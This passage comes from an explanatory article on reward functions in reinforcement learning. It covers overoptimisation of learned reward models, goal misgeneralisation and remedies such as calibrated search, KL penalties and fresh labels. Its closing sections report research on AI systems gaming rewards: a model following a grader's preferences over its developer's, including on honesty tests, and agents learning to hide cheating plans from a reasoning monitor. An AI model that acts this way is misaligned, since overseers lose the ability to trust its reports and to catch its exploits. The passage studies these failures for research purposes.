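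A simpler task shows how this can happen. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about that room and sometimes gave it a high reward by mistake. Many of the new agents trained on a single reward network did much worse than the originals. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the networks' mistakes partly cancelled out, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

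Designers can also test a reward by changing the learning algorithm, since they often fit a reward to one algorithm without noticing. Another test is to train for much longer, which exposed the flaw in the insulin reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had repaired. Passing a retraining test therefore means only that no serious fault appeared with those agents and that amount of training.

### Changing the environment

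Testing a reward in a new environment can show that it worked only by coincidence in the original one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that differed a lot from the true one but still trained a good agent in its original gridworld. In a changed version with an object that destroys the goal, the same reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

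Designers cannot think of every situation in which a car might misbehave. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* says that checking a driving reward function for loopholes by hand is impractical, and suggests starting from programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

An agent can fail in a new environment even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents learned a game in which they had to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which protected them but earned no reward. In 200-step runs, agents trained on 25-step runs collected more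 shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs.

The designer can often find the cause by comparing the return of the bad run with that of the behaviour they wanted. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward is right and the agent needs more varied training. Placing the coin in random positions more often during training made this mistake less common. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward has to change, and more varied training will not help.

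## Limiting optimisation of an imperfect reward

No test finds every error in a reward function, so designers also limit how hard the agent optimises it. They can penalise the agent for moving away from a known policy, combine several reward models, stop training early, or collect new labels on the agent's current behaviour. How well each works depends on what goes wrong during optimisation.

### Why a search finds the errors

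Suppose a reward model's score for a plan is the plan's true value plus a random error. Both are normally distributed around zero with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, so the reward model is right on average. But a plan with a very high score probably has a positive error as well as a high true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value for this case:

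expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half, so the highest-scoring of 256 plans has an average score of about 4.0 but an average true value of 2.0.

That is disappointing, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. For the true value to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest scores. Suppose instead that 1 plan in 1,000 is an exploit with a score of 10 and a true value of −5, and that the reward model scores every other plan perfectly. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan then gets:

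| Plans compared | Chance that they include an exploit | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

Training makes this worse by moving the policy further and further from the outputs the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

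### Quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, known as a gold model, as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

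To measure how far the language model had moved from the reference policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and under the reference policy. If the new policy makes each of its answers twice as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100.

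With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in true quality:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If quality peaks when choosing the best of 100 answers, the formula predicts that the gain would disappear when choosing the best of about 5 million. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit with samples of up to 60,000.

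Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for the other.

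### Later results with language models

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model.

The decline depends on how the reward model was trained. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked from up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model rated its picks lowest. In *APLOT* (2025), a reward model trained by a different method picked answers whose gold scores kept rising over the whole range tested.

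Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In a simplified setting where true values are normally distributed with spread σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the limit on the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The designer should raise K roughly in line with ln(pM). A larger K cannot raise this limit on the gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward.

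The benefit of more data grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain followed √(ln M) closely, although ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten tests. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so their rule for K is untested in reinforcement learning.

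In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found more evidence that an accurate reward model can be poor to train on. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories, but training with the verdict-only judges produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training with one reasoning judge produced a better story-writing model when the judge's accuracy was 79.2 per cent than after further training had raised the judge's accuracy to 82.3 per cent.

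The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The writers' advantage is also uncertain, because a different grader preferred the stories from verdict-only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94 per cent of the highest-rated writer's stories began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

### Robots that search against a learned reward

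An agent can exploit a reward model without any training on it, simply by using it to choose between plans. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this in simulated robots. Each robot started from a copied policy, which had learned to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner made 256 noisy variations of the copied policy's next 20 actions and scored them with a reward model learned from comparisons. It gave each variation a weight proportional to

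e^(score / λ)

and executed the first action of the weighted average. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores, so it means a harder search. Gentle search used λ = 3 and hard search used λ = 0.01. The planner predicted the result of each plan with the true simulator, so wrong predictions of the physics could not explain its failures.

The robots were two walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and an arm that opened a drawer or slid a plate. The walkers' reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. The arm's learned from 500 simulated comparisons or, for the drawer, from 300 by one of the researchers, who did not know which clip had the higher return. The table shows the average true return:

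| Task and labels | Copied policy | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, simulated | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, simulated | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Harder search cut the true return by up to 76 per cent, while the reward models' accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. The reward model trained on human labels had the highest accuracy but gave the worst result. With it, hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for the copied policy. The learned reward explains only part of the loss on Hopper, because return also fell with the true reward, when looking 20 steps ahead was not enough to prevent later falls.

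Where the researcher made a choice, the labels matched the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of pairs, but the researcher answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose removed 55 random pairs and put the rest in the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they instead removed the 55 close pairs that the researcher couldn't rank, it never did. The planner chooses between slight variations of one plan, so it needs a correct ranking of cases that look almost equally good.

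Held-out accuracy did not reveal this weakness because it measures performance on recorded clips. The drawer's reward model with 500 simulated labels had an accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's own variations correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns.

Search improved the return on a window-opening task with every number of labels tried. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search also no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, where it scored 948, but it still scored only 319 on the plate task. Search also performed poorly in other set-ups. A reward model that used camera images had an accuracy of 0.87, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. In a separate test of best-of-n sampling, using a reward model trained on 500 pairs to select from 16 noisy actions did worse than taking a single noisy action.

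### How much gain a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how much a planner can lose through the reward model's errors. Suppose the planner starts with a weight of 1 on every plan and changes the weight on plan i to wᵢ, keeping the average weight at 1. The predicted gain is then too high by the average of

(wᵢ − 1) × (error on plan i − average error)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the spread of the errors multiplied by the spread of the weights. This gives

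guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s

where σ is the error spread across the plans and s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²) is the distance moved. If the planner divides the weight equally between the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

Suppose there are 256 plans with normally distributed scores, and the error spread is 0.2. All the gains below are in units of the scores' own spread:

| Plans sharing the weight | Predicted gain | Distance moved | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed gain |
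|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Best 4 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Best 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the highest-scoring plan can lead to a loss even though the errors are small on average. With a spread of 0.2, one plan could be overrated by 3.2 while the other 255 are scored correctly, and the overrated plan would probably come top. Generating more plans makes the guarantee worse. The best of 10,000 has a predicted gain of 3.9, but it could be overestimated by up to 20.

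If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all the plans equally. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from weights that rise in a straight line above a cutoff:

w = the larger of 0 and (score − cutoff) / λ, with λ chosen so that λ × s = σ

The designer still has to estimate the error spread. In Bakshi and Bose's method, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own variations, and a program finds the share that the reward model puts in the same order. For normally distributed values,

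correlation = sin(π × (share − 0.5))

σ = spread of the scores × √(1 − correlation²)

If the reward model agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, the correlation and the error spread are both 0.71. The table's error spread of 0.2 would require agreement on about 94 pairs. If the reward model agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner does not search.

The guarantee covers only the average return of the plans chosen at one moment. The robot executes an average of their actions, which could do worse than the plans, though the measured difference was small on most tasks. The robot also replans at every step, and the bound does not cover losses that appear only beyond its 20-step horizon.

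### Calibrated search and ensembles

Bakshi and Bose compared this calibrated rule with several other remedies, including a cautious ensemble of five reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The ensemble scores each plan by the mean of the models' scores minus their standard deviation, so it penalises plans whose scores vary widely between models.

| Task and labels | Hard search | Cautious ensemble | Calibrated rule | Copied policy |
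|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 262 | 295 | 357 | 412 |
| Hopper, crowd | 356 | 374 | 539 | 502 |
| Drawer, simulated | 504 | 801 | 840 | 898 |
| Drawer, human | 216 | 261 | 852 | 898 |
| Plate, simulated | 436 | 406 | 959 | 1,111 |

The ensemble helped a lot on the drawer with simulated labels, where the planner was moving the arm to places no labelled clip had covered and the models disagreed there. It did little for the drawer with human labels and nothing for the plate. Models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and the true error spread was up to 2.8 times as large as the spread estimated from their disagreement. An ensemble also multiplies the computation for training and scoring by the number of models.

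With the calibrated rule, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. But the rule beat the copied policy only on Hopper, so in the other four cases the designer would have done better not to search. The rule was also too cautious on the window task, where searching helps.

The results in the table rely on rankings by true return, which a real designer would not have. When the researcher whose labels trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model, and the agent opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the agent opened it in every run. A labeller can't reveal errors that the reward model learned from that labeller, so someone else should do the calibration.

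### Penalties on distance from a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, designers usually limit distance with a penalty:

penalised reward = reward − β × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy)

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising distance from the reference policy made the trained policy settle closer to it, as stopping training earlier would have done. The penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

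A strong penalty also prevents real improvement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links weaker penalties with more reward hacking, but when Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, the weakest gave the best stories, with a peak rating from the gold model of 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. A weak penalty leaves room for both improvement and exploitation, and in that experiment improvement outweighed exploitation over the period measured.

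The designer also has to decide whether to measure the new policy's distance from the reference policy on actions or on the states visited. Suppose a robot chooses a corridor at the start of a 200-step run. The reference policy turns left 1 per cent of the time, while the new policy always turns left but otherwise acts the same. The divergence in actions is ln 100 = 4.6 at that step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.023 per step. The divergence in states visited is about 4.6, because the robot now spends almost the whole run in places that the reference policy reaches in only 1 per cent of runs.

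Now suppose the robot has two commands that do exactly the same thing. The reference policy uses each half the time, while the new policy always uses one. This harmless change has a divergence of 0.69 per step when measured on actions and zero when measured on states. A penalty on action divergence would therefore be 30 times larger for this change than for the change of corridor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues credit *Correlated Proxies* with showing that a different measure of distance can improve the trained policy. Divergence on states is harder to measure, though, because the designer has to estimate how often each policy visits each state, whereas the policies give the action probabilities directly.

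Either kind of penalty also needs a good reference policy, which the tests of reward repair lacked.

### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no extra reward model, but, as with hacked rubrics, finding the peak usually takes a trusted measure of quality.

The peak also moves when the set-up changes. When Raychev and colleagues kept the size of the reasoning judge fixed, their 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320 and their 8-billion-parameter writer at around step 130. A designer who chose the stopping point on the smaller model would have trained the larger one about 190 steps past its peak. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected where the peak fell, but they measured distance from the reference policy instead of training steps.

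### New labels on the agent's own behaviour

Limiting optimisation does not correct the reward model's errors, but new labels during training can correct some of them, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Bakshi and Bose used 250 of the 500 simulated labels for the drawer task on recorded clips and the other 250 on runs by a planner that used the resulting reward model. The return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, which was above the copied policy's 898 and level with the return from 2,000 labels on recorded clips.

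This helped more than any other remedy they tried, but collecting the labels requires letting a flawed agent act. With the new labels alone, the arm still failed to open the drawer in 2 of 10 runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a language model's reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

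### What models learn beyond the task

When training rewards an exploit, the model may learn more than the exploit itself. Rogero (2026) describes a harmless example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained newer models on some of those answers, so the habit spread to several versions of ChatGPT.

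A more serious possibility is that a model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured

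grader gap = rate of list comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the developer. Using two copies matters because a model trained on documents about list comprehensions might write more of them for other reasons.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed close to zero. When a user asked one late version for a random odd number, and a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

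The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended strongly on whether the documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. The early version's behaviour changed much less. A good score on an honesty test may therefore mean only that the model expects the grader to reward honesty.

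The o3 results do not show that exploitable rewards caused the change, since the run may have affected the model in many ways. Two models that Redwood Research deliberately trained to hack rewards provide more direct evidence. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap rose far less in the version based on Kimi K2.5.

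*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to hack their reward during reinforcement learning did worse on a range of misalignment tests. Making the training environments harder to exploit reduced this effect, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that hacking is allowed. Rogero describes inoculation prompting as training the model to follow instructions, even dubious ones, rather than to break rules. The researchers also tried to get the same protection by training on synthetic documents. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief, but hacking still increased its misalignment.

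Penalising the signs of hacking can make hacking harder to detect. Rogero describes research in which a second model monitored the agent's written reasoning for plans to cheat. When developers used the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, agents could learn to hide such plans from the monitor while continuing to hack.

Developers may be making progress on reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Højmark and colleagues distinguish such cheating from reward-seeking, since a model can follow the grader's preferences without using any exploit. Less cheating would therefore not rule out the dependence on the grader that they found in o3.
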